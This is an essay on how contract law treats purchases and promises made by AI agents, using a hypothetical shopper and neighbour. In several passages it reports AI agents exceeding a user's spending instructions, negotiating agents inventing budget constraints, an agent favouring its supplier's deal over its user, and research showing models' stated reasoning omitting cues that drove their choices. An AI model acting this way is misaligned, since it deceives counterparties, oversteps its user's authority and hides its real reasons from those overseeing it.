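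The outward test decides the outcome mainly when a speaker denies having meant a promise that the listener took seriously. Solan defends the test in such cases because the ordinary meaning of someone's words is usually good evidence of what they meant, and because speakers should not be able to back out once the other side has reasonably understood them to be committed. He calls the second principle formation estoppel.

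The evidentiary half of this account has critics. In a lecture on English contract law, Stevens (2014) was not persuaded that the need for certainty and the danger of fraud explain the objective approach. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1911 that a party who used ordinary words would be held to them even if twenty bishops proved that he had meant something else. If the rule were only about proof, the bishops' testimony should be enough. To explain why it isn't, Solan needs formation estoppel, which protects the listener whatever the speaker meant. In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, Cohen counts four objective theories, and the evidentiary one is only the first. So a court that accepts Toomey's conclusion about the widgets could still hold a person to a deal they never intended, if someone else reasonably believed there was a deal.

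### "My agent did it"

Hoffman agrees with most of Toomey's theory but thinks the widget example is too easy, because the agents in actual court cases will have owners. He imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent accepts a clause that requires the company to cover certain supplier losses. Managers authorised the agent but knew nothing of the clause, and by Monday the goods are arriving.

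Toomey's answer for some automated trading is that two people can agree in advance to accept whatever a program produces, and a court that enforces the result is enforcing their agreement. Hoffman doubts that most disputes will look like this. The company never agreed with each supplier to adopt the agent's output, and it may have preferred not to know what the agent was accepting.

He gives three reasons for enforcing such deals anyway. Suppliers have shipped goods because they relied on the orders. Courts and businesses could not practically investigate what people really agreed every time software made a purchase. And if "my agent did it, not me" were a complete defence, companies would use agents more recklessly and disclaim more of what the agents did. Solan quotes Randy Barnett, another contract scholar, who similarly warns that a human promisor who can escape by proving a private intention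 has an option to keep the deals that turn out well and cancel the others.

Hoffman also points to statutes such as UETA, which he reads as attributing whatever an agent does to the person who deployed it. Toomey calls this attribution a fiction and says it needs its own justification. Hoffman's three reasons seem to provide one, at least for businesses, but they don't apply equally to every part of a deal. A shop that has delivered Mara's washing machine has relied on the order, but it has probably done very little in reliance on months 2 to 36 of a service plan. Similarly, the risk of abuse is a reason to hold users to the deals they sent an agent to make, but not a reason to hold them to every term the agent accepted.

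### Intent as something the law assigns

In *The Phantom Agent*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who is also one of the people behind Delaware's proposed company for AI agents, argue that lawyers have misunderstood the problem because legal intent was never a description of anyone's actual state of mind. Courts infer it from conduct, impute it to companies, which have no minds, and hold employers responsible for acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. Gervais and Nay think courts should therefore ask whether they have good reason to treat certain conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. In electronic contracting, they say, the decision to deploy a system for transactions supplies the intent.

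In simulations designed to test how far an agent may stray from its instructions, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One was told to keep costs down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template. The agents reached agreement every time, usually in under half the permitted rounds, and wrote provisions that nobody had specified. They also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to improve their bargaining positions. Although these were only simulations, the results make it hard to maintain that a user intended each term in any ordinary sense.

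Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how much initiative the system has, whether it keeps pursuing a goal around obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and where it is used. A court might set a lower threshold in healthcare, for example, or where the users are children. The answer also depends on the legal purpose, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution.

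These factors are more useful for injuries and crimes than for deciding what a shopper agreed to. Under the first, the more the result differs from the instruction, the more appropriate it is to treat the agent's conduct as legally significant. That sensibly stops a company from dismissing its agent's behaviour as a glitch. But if courts applied it to Mara without any limit, the service plan would count for more because she never asked for it. The fourth factor has a similar problem. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw inferences against a defendant who controls a system's deployment and cannot explain its behaviour. Mara can't explain her assistant's behaviour either, but its supplier has the information needed to do so.

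They set a limit elsewhere in the article by saying that a court should ask whether the principal outwardly showed an intention to authorise "the type of transaction at issue". Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, also thinks ordinary contract doctrines are flexible enough to handle unexpected outputs.

### Finding an intention to buy the service plan

Mara's instruction is the best evidence of what she wanted. The machine was within her £400 limit, but she said nothing about a plan, let alone one that costs more than the machine. If only her instruction counts, she meant to buy the machine and not the plan. But the shop never saw the instruction, and a limit it couldn't have known about is a little like Zehmer's quiet word to his wife. The comparison isn't perfect, because Zehmer wrote the note himself, while Mara communicated nothing to the shop directly.

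Mara gave the assistant a way to pay and sent it to buy from a shop, so she clearly meant to make a legally binding purchase. This distinguishes her order from the widget messages, but it doesn't show much about which purchase she meant to make. If deploying the assistant were enough on its own, she would be equally bound to buy a piano. The "type of transaction" test rules out the piano, and the outcome then depends on how broadly the court describes the type. The shop would say that she authorised the purchase of an appliance with the usual extras, while Mara would say that she authorised one payment and got 37.

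A prior agreement to accept the agent's output would be much stronger evidence. Two companies might agree that a program will set the price of flour between them each morning. Both have accepted the method, so both intend to trade at the price it produces, within a range they could roughly foresee. They would not expect it to sell them anything else. If Mara had agreed with the shop that she would pay for anything her assistant put in the basket, the shop could rely on that. Without such an agreement, the shop would probably have to rely on the terms she accepted from the assistant's supplier, and the shop is not a party to that contract.

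The shop's best evidence is the assistant's conduct, which is also the only conduct it saw. The assistant selected the plan and submitted the order, and a person who did that would have accepted the plan. But the assistant has no legal capacity to owe £15 a month. Gervais and Nay treat "machine intent" as shorthand for an outward acceptance that must still belong to somebody. The ticked box is therefore evidence of Mara's apparent acceptance only if the shop could reasonably treat the assistant as speaking for her on service plans.

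The decision to deploy the agent seems the right place to look for an intention to create legal relations, since it shows that someone intended to do real business. But it is a poor guide to the terms of the deal, for which a court needs the instruction, any earlier agreement, and whatever the shop could reasonably conclude from Mara's own words and conduct.

One objection is that people constantly accept terms they haven't read. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to the small print on an order form for a cigarette machine because she had signed it. Solan similarly concedes that courts may enforce terms neither party thought about, because both at least intended to be bound by the contract as a whole. If that reasoning binds someone who signs without reading, it might also bind someone whose AI assistant accepts terms for them.

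Mara's wish to buy a washing machine probably does cover many terms she never read. The American jurist Karl Llewellyn argued that someone who signs a standard form agrees specifically to the few points the parties discussed and generally to the rest, as long as it isn't unreasonable. Her wish can reasonably cover the shop's delivery times and returns procedure, because she could not buy the machine without some terms of that kind. But she could easily buy it without the plan, which is a second purchase with its own price and lasts three years. The café owner also knew she was signing a form and could have read it, while Mara may not have known there was anything to read.

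### Records of what the agent did and why

If Mara and the shop go to court, each will want the assistant's logs. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman points out that lawyers use "log" for two kinds of record. A provenance record shows what the user told the agent, what it had permission to do, which tools it used and what it committed to. A fidelity record would show why the agent did these things.

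Companies are making good progress on provenance. A mandate, the signed digital record of what a user has allowed an agent to buy, already contains part of the provenance record. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a standard format for recording an agent's commitments and a rule that an agent may not make any lasting change without a record. They have not yet tested the proposal in operation. A good provenance record would show that Mara typed £400, what the shop's page looked like when the assistant read it, and whether the shop had already ticked the box for the plan.

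It would not show why the assistant took the plan. Perhaps the assistant applied the £400 limit to the machine alone, or perhaps the shop's page recommended the plan and that recommendation was decisive. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can be persuasive without being a faithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard for faithfulness. The explanation must identify every factor that causally mattered and correctly describe how those factors combined.

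Researchers often test this by planting a cue in a prompt, such as a hint that one answer is correct. If the model changes its answer to match, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In the best-known experiment, published by Anthropic in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in only about 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Those models are now old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with published weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, averaging 69.7%.

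The source of the cue also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared cues in the user's message with cues that arrived through a tool, such as a search result. When models followed a cue, their reasoning recorded the decision less often if the cue had come through a tool. Mara's assistant reads the shop's page through a tool, so if a "recommended" label there led it to add the plan, the log would be less likely to mention the label than a request from Mara herself.

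*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews more encouraging evidence that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. In other cases the reasoning can be "performative", with the model producing more text long after it has settled on an answer. A model may need written reasoning to compare eight washing machines, but it probably doesn't need any to tick a box, so its explanation of the tick deserves less trust.

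Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also argue that the planted-cue test is too harsh, because a model that leaves out a hint may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test were faithful by other measures. That criticism is fair, but it would not reassure a judge much, because the shop's recommendation could be missing from the account, and that is what the parties are arguing about.

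Courts may not even get the full text of an agent's reasoning. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5, but had to rely on summaries of the reasoning for many of the newest ones because their developers do not release the original. Anthropic, which can see more than outsiders, reported that its Mythos 5 model's reasoning about being graded was "not always verbalized".

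Asking the assistant afterwards is no better, because its answer is what Hoffman calls "a fresh sentence, composed in the asking", and may be different tomorrow. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) treats models' explanations of themselves as rationalisations, which can help people check a decision but do not reveal how the model reached it.

Experimenting on a model may be more useful than interviewing it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the causes of a model's behaviour by editing the prompt and running the model again. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 out of 30 responses. When the system renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to neutral letters, the error appeared in only 1 out of 30, so the names had apparently misled the model. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. Three tools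 for reading a model's internal activity did not improve predictions of what such edits would do.

An expert witness could do something similar for Mara by running the assistant 30 times on the saved shop page, with and without the recommendation. This would show what tends to make the assistant buy service plans, which is weaker than showing why it bought this one. The expert would need the original prompt, the page and the same version of the model, so the experiment depends on a good provenance record. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations their system produces are probably partly wrong, and they rely on the measured results instead.

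Stated reasoning still has some value as a record of what the assistant wrote. If the log contains the sentence "the plan takes the total over £400", that proves the assistant had this information, whether or not it affected the decision.

### Ambiguous terms agreed between agents

Parties who accept that they have a contract may still disagree about what it means. When the wording is unclear, American courts sometimes ask what the parties understood at the time, and lawyers may question the person who drafted it. Hoffman asks what should happen when two agents settled the wording overnight and there is nobody to question.

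The classic English case is *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), over a sale of cotton arriving on a ship called *Peerless* from Bombay. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The buyer said he had meant the first and the seller the second, and the court gave judgment for the buyer. Hoffman worries that this rare kind of accident could become common. In *Raffles*, each side at least claimed to have had a ship in mind, but two agents may agree on a phrase that no person has thought about, with no earlier dealings to help a court choose between its meanings.

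Older, fixed programs give the same output for the same input, so in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trading programs, the judges could look to what the programmer had known. It is much harder to rely on the programmer's knowledge when an agent might choose different words if run again on the same input.

Judges can often interpret a contract without anyone's recollection of the deal, because they also consider its purpose, its other terms and the customs of the trade. Suppose Mara's plan entitles her to a "replacement" if the machine is beyond repair, without specifying whether it must be new. The shop presumably sells the same plan to thousands of people, so a court can look at how the trade uses the word. If the word is still ambiguous, the court can choose the meaning less favorable to the business that wrote the plan. These methods help less when two companies' agents have invented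 a term together.

AI models may be able to help with the problem they have created. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Members of the public were right about half the time (twice the rate expected by chance), practising lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88%. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts could treat such predictions as evidence, which either side may contest, and that parties could name the model in advance in a "Choice of Model" clause.

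The experiment had a known right answer because people had written the missing term, but a term that two agents left vague might not have one. The models were right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about what deals look like. So a prediction may show what most companies would have agreed to. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it should not be presented as a finding about what these two companies meant.

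### A clause to keep agents' reasoning out of court

Hoffman has drafted a contract clause to avoid disputes over an agent's reasoning. It makes the signed order conclusive evidence of the terms. Prompts, settings, logs and stated reasoning are not part of the agreement, and neither side may use them to change, add to or interpret it. The parties also acknowledge that any account of why an agent accepted a term may not reflect the real basis for its conduct, and they waive any claim that depends on such an account. If a court admits the material anyway, they ask it to give the material no weight in interpreting the agreement.

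The clause has five exceptions. A party can still use the records to prove fraud, including that someone deliberately made an agent produce or hide a record. It can also use them to show whether the order is genuine and complete, or whether an agent stayed within its authority. It can use them to argue that the contract is invalid on grounds the law does not let people waive, such as illegality or unconscionability. Finally, the clause does not override a court order to produce the records.

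The clause makes sense given how unreliable stated reasoning is, but it also excludes the prompt as evidence of meaning, which is usually a much better record of what a person wanted. In England the clause would change less, because judges already refuse to use the parties' negotiations to interpret a contract, a rule the House of Lords confirmed in *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009).

Two companies could sensibly sign such a clause before their agents start trading. It would work less well in the terms of Mara's service plan. The exception for authority would let her produce her £400 instruction. But she might also want to use the assistant's reasoning to show that it had misread the page, and the shop would argue that she had given up any claim based on that. She could answer that the assistant accepted the clause along with the plan, so the shop must show that she agreed to the plan before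 holding her to the plan's rules on evidence.

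## Should an agent's promises to friends and neighbours bind the user?

Suppose Mara's assistant promised her neighbour a lift on Saturday morning in return for a week of dog walks, and Mara never read the messages. On Saturday she is still asleep when the neighbour gives up waiting and pays £45 for a taxi.

New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal dismissed a claim over a very similar promise between two people in *CL v HG* (2024). A woman had arranged to fly to a concert, and her partner of six and a half years agreed to drive her to the airport, stay at her house and look after her two dogs. She messaged him a pickup time the day before, but he never came. She missed the flight and had to pay for travel the next day, an airport shuttle and a kennel. The referee found that the promises were "normal give and take in an intimate relationship", and added that courts are also unlikely to enforce arrangements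 between friends or colleagues unless they show that they mean to be legally bound.

No court appears to have ruled yet on a social promise made by an AI agent. Holder and McDonald (2026) wrote in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* that English courts had not developed distinct principles for breaches involving AI. So any answer for Mara has to be based on older cases about people who made their own promises, some of whom did have to keep them.

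### Shared prizes

In *Simpkins v. Pays* (1955), a lodger sued her landlady for a share of a newspaper competition prize. For seven or eight weeks, the two women and the landlady's granddaughter had entered a contest to rank items of fashion. Each supplied one forecast, and the lodger filled in the coupon under the landlady's name. They paid the postage and entry fee in no fixed order. The landlady had said they would "go shares", but when a coupon won £750 she refused to give the lodger a third, arguing that it had only been a family arrangement. Mr Justice Sellers ordered her to pay. LawTeacher's *Simpkins v Pays* explains that the lodger had filled in the coupons as part of an agreement, not as a favour.

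A New Zealand court followed this decision in *Welch v Jess* (1976). Two friends had entered a fishing contest on Ninety Mile Beach, pooled their money and agreed to share any prize. Jess won $6,000 and kept it. The court made him share it, because an onlooker would have thought it obvious that people who pool their entry money mean to split the winnings.

The size of the prizes and the simplicity of the terms probably helped both claimants. Among three people, "go shares" means a third each. The judges also only had to divide money that had already arrived, not decide how well someone had done a household chore.

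Mara's neighbour could fairly object that the dog walks are finished too, so only Mara's side of the bargain remains. But people walk each other's dogs for many reasons, whereas they have little reason to put money into a shared competition entry except to get a share of the prize.

### Support for a daughter

In *Jones v. Padavatton* (1969), the Court of Appeal decided a dispute between a mother and her daughter. Violet Jones, who lived in Trinidad, wanted her daughter Ruby to become a barrister. Ruby was 34 and had a seven-year-old son, a comfortable flat in Washington and a job at the Indian embassy that paid $500 a month and carried a pension. Mrs Jones promised her $200 a month if she gave up the flat and the job to study in England, and Ruby moved there in November 1962. Two years later Mrs Jones bought a house in London for £6,000 so that Ruby could live in part of it and support herself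 with the rent from the other rooms. They fell out, and in 1967 Mrs Jones sued to get the house back.

All three judges decided that she could have it, but they disagreed about whether the promise of an allowance had been a contract. Lord Justice Danckwerts thought it had not. Neither woman could foresee what life in England would be like, so they needed an arrangement they could adapt, and they relied on each other's good faith.

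Lord Justice Fenton Atkinson agreed with him, mainly because of how the mother and daughter behaved later. Mrs Jones had meant an allowance in West Indian dollars, worth £42 a month, while her daughter had expected US dollars, worth £70. But the daughter took the smaller sum without complaint, and she never mentioned a legal right to an allowance when they discussed the house. During the lawsuit she refused for hours to open the door to her mother, explaining in court that "a normal mother doesn't sue her daughter".

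Lord Justice Salmon thought there had been a contract. He could not believe that either woman meant Mrs Jones to be free to stop paying after six months and leave her daughter destitute in London. The promise had no end date, so he took it to last for a reasonable time to finish the course. He put that at five years at most, which had run out by November 1967. He found no contract over the house, because those arrangements were so vague.

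Salmon's view of the allowance seems more convincing, because few people would give up a career and a pension for a promise that the other side could drop at will. But that view doesn't help Mara's neighbour much, because someone who gives up a few half-hours to walk a dog has not taken the kind of risk that makes a legal commitment likely.

### The spreadsheet and the carer

A more recent case suggests that detailed records make less difference than one might expect. In the High Court's *Kalaivani Jaipal Kirishani v George Major* (2026), a woman sued a former partner, to whom she had not been married, over household, holiday and rent costs. New Law Journal's *Love, money & the spreadsheet* (2026) puts the disputed spending at about £38,000. The couple had agreed on a rent figure and kept spreadsheets. She lost at trial and argued on appeal that the judge had demanded too much evidence that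 the couple intended to be legally bound, according to Excello Law's *High Court ruling brings clarity for cohabiting couples*.

Sir Anthony Mann dismissed the appeal. He held that the presumption against legal intention could apply to an unmarried couple because "it is the nature of the relationship which is important" (quoted in *Contract for Family Practitioners*, 2026). Withers' *High Court decision highlights cohabitation risks* adds that both partners had edited the spreadsheet to show the debt, but that it seemed absurd to suppose she would have sued over it. That last point is open to question, because Salmon had rejected a similar argument in 1968, saying that people sometimes choose out of mercy not to enforce rights they still have.

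In *Bernadette Rogers v Andrew Wills* (2025), the High Court enforced an agreement with no written terms. A daughter had given up her home and income to care for her mother full-time for several years. According to Chambers and Partners' *When family care isn't just helping out*, the evidence showed a clear understanding that she would not do this unpaid. The judge found that there was a contract, and the mother's estate had to pay her.

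Lawyers drew very different lessons from this decision. Haseldine, who represented the daughter, called it "a very rare example" of a court finding legal intention in a domestic setting (*A comment on Rogers v Wills*, 2025). Gatehouse Chambers' *Daughter entitled to sums for caring for her late mother* took it as a sign that arguing a lack of legal intention succeeds only in narrow circumstances. The spreadsheet case, which came later, supports Haseldine's view.

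The couple had no contract despite their careful written record, while the mother and daughter had one without putting anything in writing. The amount of money doesn't explain the difference, since £38,000 is a lot more than a third of a newspaper prize. How close the parties were and what one of them gave up seem to matter more than the sum or the paperwork.

### Dinners, bills, childcare and rent

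Under these cases, most agreements an assistant makes with its user's friends would not be legally binding. If it accepts a dinner invitation and Mara forgets to go, the host can't sue her for the cost of the food. If it agrees that she and another parent will take turns collecting their children from school, and she misses her turn, the other parent will probably have to pay the after-school club's charge.

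Shared bills are less certain. Suppose a friend pays £120 for dinner for three and Mara's assistant agrees that she will repay £40. The friend has spent a definite amount on her behalf, and a judge would not have to supply any missing terms, so this looks more like the lodger's claim. Between partners who pay for each other all the time, the answer would more likely be the same as in the spreadsheet case.

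Whether an agreement to share rent is binding also depends on who is sharing. If two people met through an advertisement and agreed to split £1,400 a month, their relationship is much closer to that of a landlord and tenant than to that of a couple who have just moved in together. If one stops paying, the other probably has a claim.

Childcare is most likely to become a contract when someone gives up paid work to provide it. If Mara's assistant arranges for a friend to give up two days of work a week to look after Mara's child for £700 a month, Mara would struggle to argue that this was only a favour. An assistant should ask its user before agreeing to an arrangement like this, even if it has broad permissions.

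### Does using an agent shift the presumption?

People rarely write down the terms of a lift, because it isn't worth the time, but an AI agent can do it in a second. Suppose the neighbour has an assistant too, and the two assistants turn "I'll walk the dog if you drive me to the airport" into a page of terms. It specifies five 30-minute walks, a 5.40 a.m. pick-up and a £10 charge for every quarter of an hour that Mara is late, which her assistant will pay from her card. A stranger would probably think this page was a contract. The New Zealand referee looked for an act that showed an intention to be bound, and sending a page like this could be one.

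But the formal wording here comes from the software. Danckwerts remarked that a competent draftsman, "if properly instructed", could easily write a binding contract between members of a family. The two assistants are competent enough, but neither user told them to write a contract, and Mara wanted someone to walk the dog. An assistant may write the same neat, numbered terms for a birthday party as for a lease, so the neatness is very weak evidence of what its user wanted.

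Fenton Atkinson said in the Court of Appeal that informal language between a mother and daughter didn't necessarily show that they meant to have no contract, given how close they were. By the same reasoning, courts shouldn't infer that two neighbours meant to make a contract from formal language that their software uses by default. The couple with the spreadsheet had typed in the figures themselves, and even that didn't show that they meant to be legally bound.

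The objective test leads to much the same result. If the neighbour hasn't read the page either, they can't have relied on the £10 charge. They would have a better argument if they had read the terms and turned down another lift because of them. But someone who knows how assistants write has reason to check with Mara before treating the page as a legal promise.

Holder and McDonald think the objective test can accommodate offers made by AI, provided the system works within limits set by people who intend a legal relationship. Someone who delegates a chore to avoid a few text messages has not shown that intention. So using an agent should not by itself shift the presumption, although it might shift if Mara does something personally, such as reading and approving the page.

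Payment is a better reason to treat the promise as binding than neat terms or a record. If the assistant had agreed to pay £12 a walk, the neighbour would look more like someone Mara had hired. But English judges have disagreed about whether giving lifts for money creates a contract. In *Coward v Motor Insurers' Bureau*, a man paid a colleague every week for a ride to work on the back of a motorcycle. The appeal judges found no contract, because illness, holidays and changes of shift made it unlikely that either man felt legally bound. A few years later, in *Connell v Motor Insurers' Bureau*, Lord Denning doubted that decision and said that regular lifts for money do create an informal contract.

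Automatic payment could also make the presumption irrelevant in practice. If Mara's assistant pays the neighbour £30 because she is 45 minutes late, the neighbour has no need to sue. Mara would have to go to court to get the money back, and few people would do that for £30.

### Very small contracts

An assistant that can write terms for a lift at no cost can also write a legal claim when the lift doesn't arrive. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* describes written contracts spreading into more social relationships while AI makes it cheap to argue about them. His examples mostly involve consumers and companies. One New York tenant complained about broken laundry machines and then had her rent raised by $6. She used ChatGPT to write to her landlord, who fixed the machines. The neighbour whose lift didn't arrive could use an assistant in the same way to write a stern letter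 about a £45 taxi.

Hoffman expects companies to pay less attention to such letters once anyone can send one, and to wait to see who files a complaint. That would put more pressure on small claims courts and regulators. Lord Justice Atkin's warning about a flood of such claims may have been exaggerated in 1919, since most people would never have bothered to sue over housekeeping money. The worry is more realistic when software can prepare the claim. Friends might also behave differently if they knew that every broken promise of a favour could lead to a letter.

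### Unpaid care and private life

But the presumption does harm, much of it to people who do unpaid work at home. Saprai (2018), in *Balfour V Balfour and the separation of contract and promise*, cites Michael Freeman among the feminist critics who see the presumption as a judicial policy of keeping family life private. Stephen Hedley made a similar criticism in *Keeping contract in its place* (1985). Keyes and Burns (2002), in *Contract and the family*, drew on Hedley's later work and called the reasons for refusing to enforce family agreements "ill-founded and outdated". They also pointed out that family members have probably never thought about whether their agreement is enforceable, so a judge who looks for their intention will not find one.

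As a result, someone who gives up a job to care for a relative often can't enforce the bargain they made at home, even though employees can enforce the bargains they make at work. Coore (2021), in *The Contractualisation of Care*, writes that the pressure to look after ageing parents falls particularly on daughters, and that many adult children can't afford to work fewer hours. But Coore found that Queensland law inadequately protects the parents who make such agreements, so enforcing more family promises would help some vulnerable carers but put some vulnerable parents at risk.

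Defenders of the presumption reply that courts should stay out of private life. The legal philosopher Dori Kimel, whose view Saprai discusses, thinks promises suit people who are attached to each other, while contracts suit people who want to keep their distance. If Mara could be sued for failing to give the lift, her neighbour would have less reason to see her turning up as a friendly act.

An experiment that Saprai cites offers some evidence for this worry. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel, some of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for coming late. A charge of £10 per quarter of an hour could easily have the same effect on Mara, who might decide that an extra half-hour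 in bed was worth £20.

Saprai rejects such a sharp division and sees contract as one of the ways promises shape relationships. The argument for privacy works well for lifts and dinners, where both people can walk away, but it is much weaker for a carer who has given up a home or a career. If the courts stay out of a dispute over the carer's claim, whoever owns the house and the savings keeps them.

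If an AI agent recorded everything, a daughter caring for her mother could show how many hours she had worked and exactly what her mother had promised. But an assistant will probably record payments much more fully than care, because payments pass through software and getting a child back to sleep does not. After a separation, the higher earner would have a complete account of the rent and the holidays, while the other partner would have a patchy account of everything else. Saprai also notes John Wightman's suggestion that a couple's arrangements may be informal because of the breadwinner's power, in which case the weaker partner may not feel able to ask for a record.

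The spreadsheet case shows the risk. Excello Law reports that the claimant knew from the start that her partner needed financial support. If the spreadsheet had created a contract, the partner with less money would have owed the debt. Courts should therefore use such records mainly as evidence of what each person contributed and gave up. A detailed record is poor evidence that either wanted to be able to sue.

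### Does Mara owe her neighbour the lift anyway?

Mara may have a moral obligation to keep a promise even if no court would enforce it. Whether she does depends partly on why promises create obligations, and philosophers disagree about that.

One answer is that promises give people assurance. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that if you deliberately lead someone to expect you to do something, knowing that they want to be able to count on it, you have to do it unless they release you. Mara didn't know about the lift, so she didn't deliberately lead her neighbour to expect anything. But Scanlon also had a weaker principle, that people who carelessly create an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the other person from losing out. Sometimes a warning is enough.

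This principle fits Mara's position well. She let software send messages for her and didn't read them. If she discovers the promise on the first day, before the neighbour has walked the dog or turned down another lift, she can probably put things right by saying at once that she isn't free on Saturday. A warning late on Friday night would be of little use.

Another view, which Joseph Raz and David Owens have defended in different forms, is that a promise gives the other person authority over what you do. Once Mara has promised the lift, only the neighbour can let her off, even if the neighbour could easily take a bus. On this view, it matters whether Mara allowed the assistant to promise on her behalf. People do let others make commitments for them. For example, if a secretary who manages an employer's diary accepts a lunch invitation, the employer ought to turn up, even if they haven't looked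 at the diary.

Mara asked her assistant to find a dog walker but didn't tell it what it could offer in return. She presumably expected to pay or to do a favour. Getting up at five to drive to an airport is a large favour, so it isn't clear that she authorised the offer. If she had told the assistant to offer whatever it liked, she would owe the lift from the moment it sent the message, and a prompt correction would not release her.

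Once the neighbour has walked the dog for a week, the disagreement between these views matters much less. Mara has benefited from the walks, which the neighbour provided in return for the lift. She should drive the neighbour to the airport or, if she wakes up too late, pay for the taxi. It would be unfair for her to keep the benefit and blame the assistant, which she chose to use.

### Labelling social commitments as non-binding

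Suppliers could reduce the legal uncertainty by having their AI agents label social commitments as non-binding unless the user says otherwise. Businesses have been able to do something similar with honour clauses since *Rose and Frank*. In England, the label would mostly confirm what the presumption already implies. It would make more difference in the United States, where a person suing on a bargain does not have to prove an intention to be legally bound.

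The other person has to see the label, because a note kept only in Mara's own records is a private reservation, which doesn't count under the objective test. But friends would find it strange to receive a legal disclaimer with an offer of a lift. A plainer message would work better, such as "This is Mara's assistant. I've put the lift in her calendar, but please check with her before you rely on it." This would make a legal commitment less likely and tell the neighbour how much assurance they have, whereas a label that mentioned only the courts would leave the moral obligation unchanged.

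A label also can't remove every legal obligation. The honour clause in *Rose and Frank* did not stop the individual orders from being contracts, according to Chamberlains' *Contract Law*. Similarly, Mara's assistant might arrange for her and the neighbour to do each other's shopping and label the arrangement non-binding. If it then asked the neighbour to buy £60 of groceries for her and promised that she would pay for them, the label on the general arrangement should not let her keep the food without paying.

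The main danger is that a default designed for lifts would also apply to care. If the mother in *Rogers v Wills* had used an assistant that marked every family message as non-binding, her daughter might have lost her claim in contract. She might still have recovered something, because Gatehouse Chambers says she would have been entitled to payment for her work even without a contract. But a carer should not have to depend on that, so the default should not apply when someone is going to give up work, move home or spend a lot of money. It also should not apply to people who walk dogs for a living, since they are running a business.

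If most social messages carried a label, people might also start to assume that any message without one was legally binding. The American scholar Gregory Klass distinguishes between a presumption that any clear sign of intention can displace and a rule that requires people to state their intention expressly. Courts would have to avoid turning the presumption into such a rule, because people who trust each other rarely make express statements about the law, and the weaker person may be afraid to ask for one.

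AI agents could make it easier for friends to raise the question of whether an agreement should be enforceable. Before a friend gives up two days of work a week to look after Mara's child, each person's assistant could privately ask its user whether they want the agreement to be enforceable. If Mara said no, the friend would at least find out before cutting their hours.

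## How far does the user's permission reach?

If Mara's brother had added the £540 service plan to a purchase she had capped at £400, a judge would use the law of agency to decide whether he had authority. Lawyers disagree about whether a judge can apply that law when software makes the purchase.

### Tool or agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. Software can't agree to anything, and in a comment the Institute described computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. It said that a program's malfunction, even an unforeseen one, has the same consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* points out that a legal agent has to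 be a person, so more advanced software will raise the question of what counts as a person. In a 2007 case about insurance software, an English judge said that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law.

*AI Agents are not ready* adds practical objections. Human agents owe their principals duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and can lose money if they breach those duties. An AI agent can't fulfil these duties, and the threat of liability doesn't deter it. It may also be unclear who the principal is, because trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what the software does. Lee (2025) raises a similar worry in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, but wants lawyers to adapt agency law rather than abandon it.

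Kolt (2026) also uses agency law to analyse AI agents, and treats them as actors, not tools. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, replied that the line between a tool and an actor may be thin. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software but use it as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". Lawyers have spent centuries working out what goes wrong when one person acts for another, and engineers can try to prevent the same problems by different means. For example, a shop's computer can refuse an order that an AI agent has no permission to place, which may work better than the threat of a lawsuit does against a human agent.

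These views differ on who has to prove what. If the assistant is only a tool, the order is Mara's own, as if she had ticked the box for the plan herself, and she needs a defence such as mistake to get out of it. If the rules on authority apply, the shop has to show that Mara permitted the plan, appeared to permit it, or accepted it later.

The two views also differ on loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. If the AI agent is treated as a tool, the user has no such claim against it, and the supplier's terms may promise very little.

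Most objections to treating software as an agent are about the relationship between agent and principal, such as whether the software can consent or be loyal. These objections matter if Mara wants compensation from whoever let her down, but much less to the shop's claim against her, because apparent authority and ratification depend on what Mara did. So courts could reasonably borrow the rules on authority without pretending that the software is a legal agent.

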